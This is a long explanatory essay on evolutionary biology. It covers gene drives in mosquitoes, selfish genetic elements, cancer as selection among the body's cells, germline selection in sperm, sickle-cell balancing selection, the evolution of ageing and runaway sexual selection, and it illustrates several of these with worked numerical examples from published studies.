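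That success depended on the choice of target. An earlier drive against another fertility gene stopped spreading because, by the second generation, mutations had appeared that kept the gene working but prevented the enzyme from cutting it. Another drive reached a frequency of 97% before resistant variants outcompeted it, according to *CRISPR technologies for the control and study of malaria-transmitting anopheline mosquitoes* (2025). Kyrou and colleagues chose a sequence that hardly varies between mosquitoes because they reasoned that most changes to it would sterilize females. They did not claim that resistance was impossible, and it has many more chances to arise in a wild population than in a cage.

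A population's distribution in space could matter too. *Anopheles homing suppression drive candidates exhibit unexpected performance differences in simulations* (2022) modelled a drive that also skews births towards males and had eliminated a caged population. When the simulated mosquitoes were spread over a landscape, the drive often failed to eliminate them, and driving and ordinary genes persisted together.

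More recent work has moved towards drives that last without killing the population, or that kill it and then disappear. In *Long-term stability and performance of Cas9/guide RNA-based gene drives in anopheline mosquitoes* (2026), a drive that leaves females fertile reached every mosquito in three cages by generation 3 and was still there after 35 generations, with no sign of resistance. *A male-drive female-sterile system for the self-limited control of the malaria mosquito* (2025) describes a construct that passes to nearly all offspring but sterilizes every daughter that inherits it, so it can spread only through sons. *Malaria control*, a SciDev.Net article from November 2026, reports that gene-drive research is nearing Africa.

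### Why most genomes hold together

Although the condition for a driver to spread is easily met, genomes still work, partly because a driver harms the other genes in its carrier. Genes on other chromosomes share the loss of fertility but get none of the extra transmission. If c is 0.3, a carrier with a mutation that switches off the driver and restores the lost fertility has 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as many offspring as a carrier without the mutation. Such suppressor mutations therefore spread, and they can arise at many places in the genome. Suppressors of sex-ratio drivers have a further advantage. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, and genes that restore the production of sons spread through those sons.

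*Stellate*, a gene on the X chromosome of fruit flies, has a suppressor of this kind on the Y. The suppressor produces small RNAs that silence *Stellate*. When researchers partly weaken the silencing, 60–80% of a male's offspring are daughters. Males in which *Stellate* is highly active are sterile.

Meng and Yamashita found why the drive is so weak even without the suppressor. *Stellate*'s protein damages sperm. In the first division of meiosis, it usually goes to one side, more often the side with the Y. In the second division, it usually goes to one side again, which spares about half of the Y-bearing sperm. The most likely result is two X-bearing sperm for every Y-bearing one. The measured share of X-bearing sperm averaged 73%, just under the 75% threshold in their model, though individual measurements ranged from 56% to 82%. This weakness keeps the population alive, but males still lose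 some of their sperm. In the model, a weak driver also eventually replaces all other X chromosomes, but takes longer than a strong one.

Many drivers have no known suppressor, and costs to carriers appear to limit their spread. Fisher and colleagues studied a driving X chromosome in another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Males that carry it have almost no sons. These males, and females with two copies, died more often than other flies. Females with two copies also had fewer offspring than other females, while females with one copy had the most. In a model based on these measurements, the driver never completely replaced the normal X. The model predicted higher frequencies than field surveys find, probably because it let each female mate only once. Males with the driver have fewer sperm and do badly when a female mates with several males, as happens in nature.

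When a driver stops spreading because of the harm it causes, that harm continues. The t-haplotype, a driving stretch of chromosome in mice, gets into more than 90% of a carrier's sperm, but embryos with two copies die. These deaths keep it from taking over, so it can persist indefinitely, with embryos dying in each generation. By contrast, if R2d2 finished spreading, its harm would end. Every mother would have two copies, leaving no other version to displace, and litters would return to normal.

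Most genes in a present-day animal follow the 50% rule. The rule can last without anyone enforcing it because other genes can suppress those that break it, and breaking it can reduce the carrier's fitness. Even when genes are transmitted fairly, the carrier's own cells can still compete with each other.

It is much less certain how normal this harmony has been over evolutionary time, because the drivers that succeed are the hardest to detect. Once every animal has two copies of a driver, inheritance looks fair again. A driver silenced by a suppressor is just as hard to see. Ågren and Clark note that many come to light only when biologists cross different populations or species and some offspring inherit the driver without its suppressor. Populations that a driver wiped out are missing from the record. Geneticists found R2d2 because it was still spreading in mice whose DNA they were already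 tracking across generations.

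## Cancer and selection among the body's own cells

A human body has about 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilized egg. Copying errors make them differ genetically, and some differences affect how fast a cell multiplies. Lewontin's three conditions therefore hold inside a single body, and cancer is the best-known result.

### From mutation to tumour

Mutation supplies the variation that selection acts on. Lawson, Abascal and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, estimate that a cell in the lining of the mouth gains about 23 single-letter changes to its DNA each year. When the cell divides, both daughter cells inherit them. Most of these changes make no difference, but a few, called driver mutations, make a cell divide more often, die less readily or keep dividing when it should have matured.

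A mutation that gives a cell even a slight reproductive advantage can produce a large clone, which is the set of descendants of a single cell. Skin and similar tissues renew themselves from stem cells. When a stem cell divides, on average one daughter remains a stem cell, so the number of stem cells stays constant. If a mutation raises that average from 1 to 1.05, the mutant will have 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, stem-cell descendants on average after 100 rounds of division.

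*The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (Nowell, 1976) describes how the descendants of one cell become a tumour. A normal cell acquires a change that frees it from some of the controls on growth, and it outgrows its neighbours. Its descendants are genetically less stable than normal cells and produce many variants. Nearly all of these disappear, because their metabolism is defective or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant has a further advantage, and its descendants become the largest group. After several such rounds, the cells can invade nearby tissue and spread to other organs. Along the way they tend to lose the structures they needed for their work in the body.

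Nowell had good evidence that most tumours start from one cell. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of her two X chromosomes, and normal tissue is a mixture of both kinds of cell. In women whose two X chromosomes carry different versions of a certain enzyme, all the cells of a tumour typically make the same version. Evidence for the later steps came from chronic granulocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the bone marrow. In 85–90% of typical cases, the cancer cells share one particular abnormal chromosome. The disease usually stays mild for several years, and often worsens when a new group of cells with further chromosome changes, such as a second copy of the abnormal one, takes over.

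According to *Cancer evolution*, a review of the field, researchers largely overlooked Nowell's model and pictured a tumour as a succession of uniform populations. Gloria Heppner challenged this picture by showing that a tumour's cells differ genetically. That diversity makes cancer hard to cure. Greaves and Maley (2012) point out in *Clonal Evolution in Cancer* that a treatment can kill most of a tumour while selecting for the cells that resist it.

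The cells that win this competition nearly always die with the patient. A lung tumour may contain billions of descendants of one cell, but none of them can become an egg or a sperm. Selection still favours the tumour cells because it acts on how fast cells are multiplying now.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Driver mutations are also common in people without cancer. Martincorena (2019), in *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues*, summarizes the first surveys. In sun-exposed skin from four people aged 55 to 73, about one cell in four carried a positively selected mutation in a cancer gene. In the oesophagus, clones with such mutations covered most of the surface by middle age. Some of these clones appear in early childhood, and alcohol makes them spread faster, according to *From chronic airway injury to lung cancer*.

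To find driver mutations, the ones that help cells spread, geneticists compare mutations that alter a gene's protein with mutations that leave it the same. Mutation alone would produce the two kinds in a predictable ratio. If a gene has more protein-altering mutations than that ratio predicts, cells with those mutations must have multiplied more than others. Lawson and colleagues applied this test to cheek swabs that 1,042 volunteers sent in by post. They found 46 genes under positive selection and about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10–20% of cheek cells carried one. Several essential genes had fewer disabling mutations than expected, because cells that lose such a gene tend to die out.

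Few of these clones become cancers. Martincorena explains that a cancer usually needs several driver mutations in the same cell, while most cells in normal tissue have one or none. The clones also tend to stay small, which lowers the risk because a clone of a million cells has a thousand times as many chances to acquire a second driver as a clone of a thousand.

Some of the spreading cells may even be safer than the ones they replace. By middle age, more than 30% of the cells in a normal oesophagus have a mutation in the gene *NOTCH1*, but only about 10% of oesophageal cancers do. *The sculpting of somatic mutational landscapes by evolutionary forces* concludes that *NOTCH1* mutants turn into cancer less often than chance would predict. The gene *TP53* shows the opposite pattern. Lawson and colleagues found *TP53* driver mutations in about 3% of cheek cells from people aged 65 to 85, whereas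 69% of head and neck cancers have mutations in the gene. Mutations in both genes increase a cell's fitness, but those in *TP53* are far more dangerous to the person. Martincorena suggests that doctors might one day prevent cancers by helping benign clones to crowd out dangerous ones.

### Selection among the stem cells that make sperm

A mutation in a man's testis, unlike one in his skin, can reach his children. Sperm come from stem cells that divide throughout a man's adult life. If a mutation helps one of these stem cells multiply, its clone spreads along the tubules of the testis and produces a growing share of the sperm. Unlike a driving gene, the mutation still gets into only half of the sperm that each mutant stem cell produces, but it reaches more sperm overall because there are more mutant stem cells.

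For *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* (2025), Neville, Lawson and colleagues sequenced 81 semen samples from 57 men aged 24 to 75. Nearly every mutation appeared in only one of the sampled sperm. Ordinary sequencing cannot distinguish such rare mutations from its own errors, so the researchers used a method that checks the two strands of each DNA molecule against each other. They found 40 genes under positive selection, 31 of which were not previously known to be. Mutations in most of the 40 cause developmental disorders in children or predispose them to cancer.

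The study also estimated the share of sperm carrying a mutation that would probably cause disease in a child who inherited one copy. Mutation alone should have produced 0.73% at age 30 and 1.6% at age 70, but the observed figures were 2% and 4.5%. Selection thus appears to raise the number of known disease-causing mutations two- to threefold at any given age, in addition to the increase as men get older. Among men over 50, 3–5% of sperm carried a disease-causing mutation.

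The role of selection is less certain than these totals suggest. On average, 3.3% of the men's sperm carried a likely disease-causing mutation. Mutation alone accounts for 1.2 percentage points and known drivers for another 1.1. The remaining 1.0 has no identified source. Neville and colleagues take it as a sign of undiscovered drivers, but it could also be partly due to errors in the predicted mutation rates. The proportion of affected births is probably lower than 3%, since most fathers are younger than these men were, and some of the mutations may prevent fertilization or kill the embryo.

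A follow-up study, *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* (Neville, Neuser and colleagues, 2026), examined the sperm of 127 men whose children had developmental disorders caused by new mutations. These fathers had no more mutations than 36 control donors, and selection had favoured much the same genes in both groups. In 13 families, the child's mutation was a likely driver, but the researchers could not detect it in the father's sperm. They did find several of the same mutations in other men's sperm. Most of the fathers seem to have been unlucky, with the same risk as other men of their age. But six had acquired a harmful mutation as embryos, and between 0.7% and 14.8% of their sperm carried it.

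Among 110 of the fathers, whom the researchers recruited without regard to any particular gene, known drivers made up about 18% of the disease-causing mutations in sperm. Mutations from the father's own embryonic development made up 8%, and other mutations that accumulate with age made up 74%. Selection that geneticists can identify therefore accounts for a minority of the risk, though the 74% may include undiscovered drivers.

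Mutations that help a father's stem cells multiply can harm his child. Mutations in the gene *FGFR2* cause Apert syndrome, in which the bones of the skull fuse too early and the fingers and toes are joined. The same mutations help stem cells in the testis multiply, usually without affecting the father's health. Selection among people works against such mutations. In 2025, Neville and colleagues looked at 31 genes in which disabling mutations spread in the testis. In 27 of them, such mutations are rarer in the general population than mutation alone would make them, because carriers have fewer surviving children. This keeps the disorders rare, but only through the early deaths or childlessness of those who have them, and the same mutations keep arising in other men.

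### Cancers that outlived their first host

Cancers usually die with their host, but a few have survived by spreading from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils, marsupial carnivores about the size of a small dog, bite each other's faces when they mate or fight over a carcass. Living cancer cells pass from the mouth of one devil into the wound of another, and the resulting tumours usually kill the new host. The cells of this cancer, devil facial tumour disease, are still dividing decades after the death of the female in which it arose. According to *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025), they all descend from that one female, and the cancer arose between 1982 and 1991.

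An animal's immune system normally destroys another animal's cells. It recognizes them by the MHC molecules on their surface, which differ between individuals. The devil cancer avoids destruction by making fewer of these molecules. A second cancer, which began in a male devil between 2009 and 2012, still makes some of them, and researchers don't know how it survives the immune response.

The University of Tasmania's *Study quantifies devils' decline due to facial tumour disease* (2021) reports that Tasmania had about 53,000 devils in 1996 and 17,000 at the time of the study. Australian Geographic (2026) gives a current figure of 15,000. Forecasts show the decline levelling off at around 12,000, and no monitored population has died out. Storfer and colleagues consider extinction unlikely, although in the latest model they review, devils survived for 50 generations in only 77% of simulations.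 The second cancer has so far done less damage than biologists feared. In July 2026, the University of Tasmania's *Tasmanian devils showing signs of coexistence with second cancer* reported that it was spreading slowly and that the affected populations were stable.

Devils are evolving too. Tumours now shrink or disappear in some animals, and Storfer and colleagues found genetic differences between these devils and others. The ecologist Menna Jones, who has tracked the disease since 1999, told Australian Geographic that resistant animals are becoming more common and that the species is out of danger. But Ruth Pye, a veterinarian who works on a vaccine, sees no convincing evidence that survival has improved. She also warns that devils able to fight the tumour tend to lack one of the MHC genes, so the species may become less able to respond to other diseases as these devils become more common.

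Dogs have a much older cancer of this kind, which spreads through mating. Australian Geographic gives its age as 4,000 to 11,000 years and reports that it is rarely fatal today because most dogs have evolved resistance. Such cancers are very rare because the cells must reach a new host alive and then survive its immune system.

### How bodies restrain their cells

Most animals start life as a single cell, which removes nearly all genetic variation among the new body's cells. The cells are genetically identical at first, so by Hamilton's rule a skin cell loses nothing by giving up reproduction, since the eggs or sperm it helps support carry the same genes. The single-cell start also exposes harmful variants to selection among organisms. If animals grew from clumps of cells, a fast-dividing mutant could travel in the clump from one generation to the next. A fertilized egg either lacks the mutation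 or passes it to the whole body, which then usually fails to develop.

The cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, called the germ line, separate from the rest of a human embryo within the first few weeks. After that, a mutation in the gut or the skin cannot be passed to a child, however far it spreads. The germ line also mutates slowly. In men who gave both blood and sperm, Neville and colleagues found that mutations accumulated almost eight times as fast in the blood as in the sperm.

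Damaged cells can also destroy themselves. The gene *TP53* encodes a protein, p53, that stops a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or triggers its death. A cell that loses p53 can keep dividing despite such damage, which helps explain why so many tumours lack a working copy of the gene.

The immune system kills some of the abnormal cells that remain. Lawson and colleagues found indirect evidence of this in two genes, *HLA-A* and *B2M*, that cells need in order to display fragments of their proteins to immune cells. Mutations in both are common in head and neck cancers but give cells little or no advantage in the normal lining of the mouth. Evading the immune system seems to help cells only later, when a tumour has become abnormal enough to provoke an immune attack. Transplant patients who take drugs to suppress their immune systems also develop more cancers. Viruses cause many of these cancers,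 so part of the protection comes from controlling viruses.

### Why large animals do not get much more cancer

Every additional cell is another place where a cancer could start. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans have about a thousand times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet have a similar risk of cancer. Biologists call this Peto's paradox. If a human cell were as likely to become cancerous as a mouse cell, and just 1% of mice got cancer, practically every human would get it.

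Within a species, individuals with more cells tend to get more cancer. Tall people get somewhat more than short people, and large dogs more than small ones. Across species, some surveys of zoo animals find no relation between size and cancer, while others find modestly more cancer in larger species, though the increase is far smaller than the difference in cell numbers.

The usual explanation is that large, long-lived species have evolved stronger controls. A rough calculation shows how small the change can be. Suppose a cancer needs k particular mutations in one cell, and each has a probability u of having occurred by a given age. With N cells, the expected number of cancers is about

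N × uᵏ

If u is one in a thousand, requiring one more mutation cuts the risk by a factor of a thousand, enough to offset a thousandfold increase in N. Species have evolved different solutions. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, compared with one in humans, though most of the extra copies are incomplete. Elephant cells die more readily than human cells when their DNA is damaged. Bowhead whales, which can live for 200 years, repair broken DNA unusually well.

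The same formula shows why cancer becomes more common with age even if the controls stay equally strong. If u grows in proportion to age and k is 6, doubling the age multiplies the risk by 2⁶, or 64. Selection helps explain why the rise comes after two or three years in mice and after several decades in humans. Most wild mice die of cold, hunger or predators within about a year, so a gene that prevented cancer in the third year would hardly ever affect how many offspring a mouse had.

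Suppose a cancer kills 1% of animals before they can breed. A gene variant that prevents it raises expected offspring by about 1%. If the same cancer strikes when animals have already had 98% of their offspring, the variant raises expected offspring by only 0.02%, although it prevents just as many painful deaths. An advantage that small can easily be lost by chance or outweighed by slight harm earlier in life. Strong controls against cancer can do such harm, because tissues need dividing cells to repair themselves. Mice bred with a permanently overactive form of p53 had fewer tumours but aged early and died sooner. Some human controls weaken with age. The thymus, where an important class of immune cells matures, begins to shrink in childhood, and by old age most of it has turned to fat.

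## Why inherited disease and ageing persist

Cancer in old age persists partly because it comes too late to greatly reduce how many offspring people have. But most African children born with sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, used to die of it before they were five, when selection against a harmful gene should be at full strength. Yet the disease is common. *The Epidemiology of Sickle Cell Disease in Sub‐Saharan Africa* (Ranque, Tshilolo and Williams, 2026) cites an estimate that about 405,000 babies were born with its main form in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021.

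### Sickle-cell disease and malaria

Sickle-cell disease comes from a variant, S, of a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In people with two copies (SS), red blood cells become stiff and curved and block small vessels, which causes severe pain, anaemia and early death. People with one copy of S and one of the ordinary variant A (AS) are usually healthy and rarely get severe malaria. People with two copies of A don't have the disease, but they lack this protection against malaria.

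Let carriers (AS) have a fitness of 1, AA people 1 − s and SS people 1 − t. If q is the frequency of S and people mate at random, a copy of S has a chance q of sharing a body with another S, and a copy of A has a chance 1 − q of sharing one with another A. The average fitness of each variant's carriers is therefore

1 − tq for S, and 1 − s(1 − q) for A.

While S is rare, nearly every copy is in a healthy carrier, so S spreads. The more common it becomes, the more of its copies end up in people with the disease. The two averages are equal when tq = s(1 − q), which gives

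q = s/(s + t)

S becomes more common when it is below this frequency and rarer when it is above it. With s = 0.15 and t = 0.9, S settles at about 0.14. About 2% of babies then have the disease, 24% are carriers and 73% are AA.

The population's average fitness is 0.87 at this frequency of S, higher than at any other. Without S, it would be 0.85. If all the losses are deaths in childhood, malaria kills about 110 AA children in every thousand births, instead of the 150 it would kill without S, and sickle-cell disease kills about 18. Fewer children die in total, but some die of a disease that would not exist without S. Selection cannot preserve the protection without the disease, because when two carriers have children, a quarter of those children are SS on average.

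### How realistic the numbers are

Hedrick (2012), in *Resistance to malaria in humans*, estimated s without using the equilibrium formula. In a Gambian study, only seven of 619 children with severe malaria were carriers, compared with 66 of 510 outpatients, so a carrier's odds of severe malaria were about 8% of other children's. If malaria mortality is 10%, the carriers' advantage is 0.1 × 0.92, or about 0.09. The mortality figure is the least certain part of this estimate, and 7%, which Hedrick also mentions, would give 0.06. His figures for Burkina Faso imply an s of about 0.12 and a t of about 0.89, which give S an equilibrium frequency of 0.12.

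Elguero, Délicat-Loembet and colleagues (2015), in *Malaria continues to select for sickle cell trait in Central Africa*, tested 3,959 people in villages across Gabon. About 22% carried one copy of the sickle cell gene and nobody had two, which fits the high death rate of SS children. They also got an s of 0.12, but they calculated it from the equilibrium formula, so it cannot confirm that formula. The differences between villages are better evidence, because carriers were more common where malaria was more common. The implied s rose from 0.09 where fewer than 20% of people were infected to 0.135 where more than 60% were.

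A t of 0.9 is reasonable for the past but too high for today. A survey in northern Nigeria in the early 1970s found one person aged five or over with the disease, when the number of carriers implied there should have been 53. For deaths before age five, Ranque and colleagues report estimates of 50–90% from a later review and 29–49% from recent studies of whole populations or families. The share of babies found by newborn screening to have the SS form ranges from 0.1% in central Malawi to 2.2% in the Congolese city of Kisangani. The illustrative 2% is near the top of that range, while an s of 0.1 would give 1%.

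The balance between A and S gives the highest average fitness possible with those two variants alone. A third variant, C, which occurs in West Africa, also protects against malaria, and having two copies of C causes little or no illness. Hedrick calculates that a population with only C would have an average fitness about 11% higher than one with A and S in balance. C should eventually take over in Burkina Faso, but this would take about 5,000 years from the A–S balance. That is twice as long as it would take if S were absent, because people with one S and one C are often ill.

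The formula also has no term for pain, so other things being equal, a painful disease becomes more common when it becomes less deadly. If medical care lowered t to 0.4 while malaria stayed as dangerous as before, S would settle at 0.27, and over 7% of babies would have the disease. The change would take many generations, and better care usually comes with less malaria, which lowers s too.

### Why bodies deteriorate

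Ageing affects nearly everyone who lives long enough, and it reduces survival and fertility. The biologist August Weismann suggested in 1881 that death clears away worn-out individuals for the good of the species. Peter Medawar, a British biologist, objected that this explanation assumes old individuals are worn out, which is what it should explain.

Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, reconstructs Medawar's argument, which starts with a population that doesn't age. Medawar imagined test tubes that break by accident and an experimenter who replaces them. An old tube is as good as a new one, but there are fewer old tubes because they have had more time to break. Suppose 10% break each year and the survivors all reproduce at the same rate. About 35% of tubes reach the age of 10, and 4% reach 30. A defect that shatters every tube at 10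 eliminates 35% of expected offspring, while the same defect at 30 eliminates only 4%. Selection against the later defect is weaker, even though the tubes were in perfect condition until the defect shattered them.

William Hamilton gave the general formula in 1966. The strength of selection against a small increase in deaths at age a is

F(a) = (1/T) ∫ l(x) b(x) e^(−rx) dx, taken over all ages x from a onwards.

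Here l(x) is the share of newborns who survive to age x, b(x) is their birth rate at that age, r is the population's growth rate and T is the generation time. F(a) is the reproduction expected, at birth, to occur after age a. It stays constant until the first age of reproduction and then falls to zero. The exponential gives later births less weight because each is a smaller share of a growing population. Giaimo notes that some other measures of selection do not always decline with age, and that some species seem not to age.

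Medawar concluded that harmful mutations with late effects would accumulate. His example was Huntington's disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system that usually begins after 30, when many carriers have already passed on the gene. In 1957 the American biologist George Williams added that selection could favour a gene with harmful late effects if it also helped its carrier early in life. In the test-tube population, a mutation that shatters every tube carrying it at 30 reduces the number of offspring by 4.24%. If the mutation also raises the rate of reproduction by 5%, those tubes leave 1.05 × 0.9576, or about 1.005, times as many offspring as tubes without it, a gain of about half a per cent. The mutation would spread until no tube lived past 30.

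*Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* (Austad and Hoffman, 2018) reviews experiments on mutations that weaken the gene *daf-2* in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The mutants live twice as long as normal worms but have 18–23% fewer offspring, and the loss comes early in life. When researchers kept the two kinds together, the long-lived worms died out within four generations, or within three if food came only at intervals. The doubled lifespan is partly due to laboratory conditions, though, since a similar mutant had no survival advantage in soil. In a direct test of the effect of early deaths, researchers killed fruit flies at random, at a high rate in some populations and a low rate in others. After 60 generations, the flies from the high-mortality populations matured earlier and had shorter lives.

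The evidence in humans is statistical. Long and Zhang (2023), in *Evidence for the role of selection for reproductively advantageous alleles*, analysed 276,406 people of British ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They scored each person on gene variants associated with having a first child early. At the death rates in the data, 80.0% of 40-year-olds with scores in the top third would reach 76, compared with 83.9% of those in the bottom third. Of 583 variants associated with reproduction, 123 also affected survival. The version that favoured reproduction shortened life in 98 of these and lengthened it in 25, whereas random sets of similar variants split almost evenly.

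The difference in survival remained among people with the same number of children, so the strain of having children cannot fully explain it. But Long and Zhang point out that some variants may act through social factors. A variant that makes people leave school earlier might lead to both earlier children and a shorter life. Their evidence that selection currently favours these variants is also weaker. Of the 98 variants, twelve became more common and two became rarer between people born in the early 1940s and those born in the late 1960s. Only six of these changes, all increases, passed a further check against chance.

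Other evidence on trade-offs is mixed. The Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* reports that blocking reproduction lengthens life by about 10% on average, based on 117 species in zoos and aquariums and 71 earlier studies. But Cattelan and Valenzano (2026), in *Early-life reproductive success predicts lifespan*, found that male killifish with greater early reproductive success lived longer. They attribute this to differences in general quality, which make some fish better at both reproducing and surviving. Such differences could hide a trade-off within each fish, but the result shows that a difference in lifespan is not enough to infer a trade-off.

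The simplest version of the theory, in which selection on survival stops at menopause, also wrongly predicts that human death rates rise steeply soon afterwards. *Why Men Matter* notes that 31% of people in hunter-gatherer populations live past 55. Men can father children at that age, so selection can still favour genes for survival, which their daughters also inherit. Selection can also act against some diseases of old age because they occasionally strike early. In a simulation in *Selection on Alleles Affecting Human Longevity and Late-Life Disease* (Drenos and Kirkwood, 2010), these early cases were enough to slowly reduce the frequency of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's and heart disease.

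### Mutation load and mismatch

New mutations keep arising while selection removes old ones, and the resulting loss of average fitness is called the mutation load. According to *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, each person starts life with about a hundred new mutations, of which at least two are harmful by a conservative estimate. Mild mutations add as much to the load as severe ones because they last proportionally longer. A mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by 10% lasts about ten generations on average, and one that reduces them by 1% lasts about a hundred. The size of the human load is still a puzzle. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* describes the traditional model, in which 2.2 harmful mutations per person reduce average fitness to e^(−2.2), or 0.11. Women would then need about 18 children each to keep the population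 constant. They have never averaged close to that many, so the model must be missing something.

Mismatch occurs when the environment changes faster than genes do. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a situation in which once-adaptive gene variants are no longer favoured. A taste for sweet things helped people find ripe fruit when food was scarce, but now it also leads them to soft drinks. The sickle-cell variant is a mismatch in countries without malaria. Elguero and colleagues call the disease the most important genetic disorder in France, where it affects one birth in 2,400. Without malaria, s is zero and S is only harmful, but it disappears slowly because most copies are in healthy carriers. Starting from a frequency of 0.14, with t still at 0.9, it would take about eight generations to halve. Longer lives create mismatches too, because some genes have harmful late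 effects that few people used to live long enough to suffer.

### Which harms show indifference to wellbeing

If mutation stopped and the environment never changed again, selection would gradually remove the mutation load and the mismatches between genes and environment. But it would still maintain sickle-cell disease, as long as A and S were the only variants, and the harm that genes increasing early reproduction cause later in life.

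Mutation load and mismatch are poor evidence that selection acts regardless of wellbeing. Both would exist even if the happiest animals always left the most offspring, because mutations would still do damage and environments would still change. Huntington's disease is better evidence, although selection only fails to remove it and does not favour it. Selection against the disease is weak because carriers have only slightly fewer offspring, and the suffering it causes does not make that selection any stronger.

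Selection maintains sickle-cell disease, which is a harm, but S prevents more deaths than it causes. A planner who could choose only the frequency of S, and who wanted to minimize deaths, would choose the frequency that selection produces. If the planner also counted pain, and judged the disease to be twice as bad as its deaths alone, t would double to 1.8 in the planner's calculation and the best frequency would fall to 0.15/1.95, or 0.077. About 0.6% of babies would then have the disease instead of 2%. Selection produces the higher figure because pain affects the frequency of S only to the extent that it reduces the number of offspring.

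The trade-offs that Williams described are the strongest evidence that selection maximizes fitness rather than wellbeing. A gene that leads its carriers to have children earlier but makes them ill later in life can spread because of the earlier reproduction, however much the illness makes them suffer. More effective selection would spread it faster. The same applies to ornaments that attract mates, which can spread even if they shorten an animal's life.

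## Runaway sexual selection and evolutionary arms races

Long tails can spread through a bird population even if they make males easier for predators to catch, as long as enough females prefer long-tailed males. Ronald Fisher explained how such a preference could grow along with the ornament, even if females gained nothing from it except long-tailed sons.

### Fisher's runaway

Suppose males differ slightly in tail length and some females prefer longer tails, perhaps because long-tailed males once flew better. These females mate mostly with long-tailed males. Their offspring inherit genes for the preference from their mothers and genes for a long tail from their fathers, although only the daughters choose mates and only the sons grow the tail. After a few generations, animals carry both kinds of gene more often than they would by chance. According to *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic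 parameters under preferential mating*, most biologists attribute this correlation to the pattern of mating rather than to genes that affect both traits, because the senses and nerves behind a preference usually have little in common with the ornament.

When females prefer long tails, long-tailed males have more mates, so genes for long tails spread. Genes for the preference spread with them because the two traits are correlated, even though choosy females have no more offspring than other females. The stronger preference then gives long-tailed males a bigger advantage, and both traits keep growing.

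Males' tails stop getting longer over generations when the loss in survival matches the gain in mating. Suppose a longer tail gives a male 50% more mates if he lives to breed, but makes him 20% less likely to do so. He can expect 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, times as many offspring as a short-tailed male, so the tail spreads. An even longer tail that doubled his mates but halved his chance of surviving would give him no more offspring than a short one. Once the first tail has spread to every male, none has a mating advantage, because each offspring still has only one father, but all the males are still 20% less likely to live to breed.

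Lande (1981) turned Fisher's verbal argument into a mathematical model of species in which males contribute nothing but genes. If the preference itself has no cost, the average changes per generation are

change in ornament = ½ G β

change in preference = ½ B β

Here G is the heritable variance of the ornament and B is its genetic covariance with the preference. The strength of selection on the ornament, β, is positive when the gain in mating exceeds the loss in survival. The factor of ½ is there because only males have the ornament. Each average preference has a tail length at which β is zero and both traits stop changing.

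Lande found that a population may settle at such a balance or move away from it, depending on its genetics and where it starts. Suppose tails are 10 mm short of the balance, and each extra point of preference makes the balancing length 5 mm longer. If B/G is 0.1, every millimetre of growth raises the preference by 0.1 points and the balancing length by 0.5 mm, so tails catch up after growing 20 mm. If B/G is 0.3, every millimetre of growth raises the balancing length by 1.5 mm, so tails fall further behind as they grow. This second case is runaway in the strict sense, and it ends only because of something outside the simple model, such as a steeper rise in deaths or a lack of further genetic variation.

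*Evolution of female multiple mating* describes a simulation in which neither preference nor display reduced fitness, and both increased together until they reached the program's numerical limit. The evidence from real animals is weaker. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* points out that researchers have often failed to find the genetic correlation that the process requires, although it is hard to measure. In that paper's model, females adjust their choices to their social surroundings, and a runaway can sometimes start with a weaker correlation.

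### Ornaments as honest signals

Another explanation is that ornaments indicate a male's quality. If a long tail is harder for a sick male to carry than for a healthy one, only healthy males gain by growing it. Suppose a long tail increases a surviving male's mates from one to two, but reduces a healthy male's chance of surviving to breed from 90% to 70% and a sick male's from 60% to 20%. The healthy male's expected matings rise from 0.9 to 1.4, while the sick male's fall from 0.6 to 0.4. A female who chooses a long-tailed male therefore gets a healthy mate, and if his health is heritable, her offspring benefit.

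The two explanations are compatible. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* treats Fisher's process as the starting point to which other benefits are added, because preference and signal can become correlated in either case. Honest signals can also reduce survival. In the example, the tail makes even the strong male less likely to survive, and if it did not reduce survival, weak males would grow one too.

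### Does sexual selection harm populations?

In theory, sexual selection can either harm or benefit a population. Exaggerated male traits use up resources that could have gone into survival, and when a few males father most of the offspring, the population loses genetic variety. But if males with many harmful mutations rarely win mates, the next generation, including daughters, inherits fewer of those mutations.

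Fossils offer a rare chance to test the effects of sexual selection against actual extinctions. Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, studied 93 species of tiny crustaceans with hinged shells that lived in what is now Mississippi between about 84 and 66 million years ago. Males in this group have longer shells than females, to make room for a large sperm pump, so the researchers used the difference in size and shape between the sexes as a measure of how much males invested in reproduction.

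A species can be missing from a layer of rock because it had died out or because no fossils of it survived there. To distinguish these cases, the study used methods that ecologists developed to estimate survival by repeatedly trapping wild animals. The estimated extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for the species with the highest male investment, which implies that they last 1.6 million years on average, and 0.06 for those with the lowest, which implies 15.5 million years. Out of 576 statistical models, those in which extinction depended on the difference between the sexes received 99.3% of the support. Results were similar for rocks several hundred kilometres away in Alabama.

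This evidence is correlational. It concerns sperm competition, since living relatives show no sign that males use their shells to attract females or fight rivals. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods*, also found a shift away from high male investment across the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs. Most of that shift came from changes within surviving genera.

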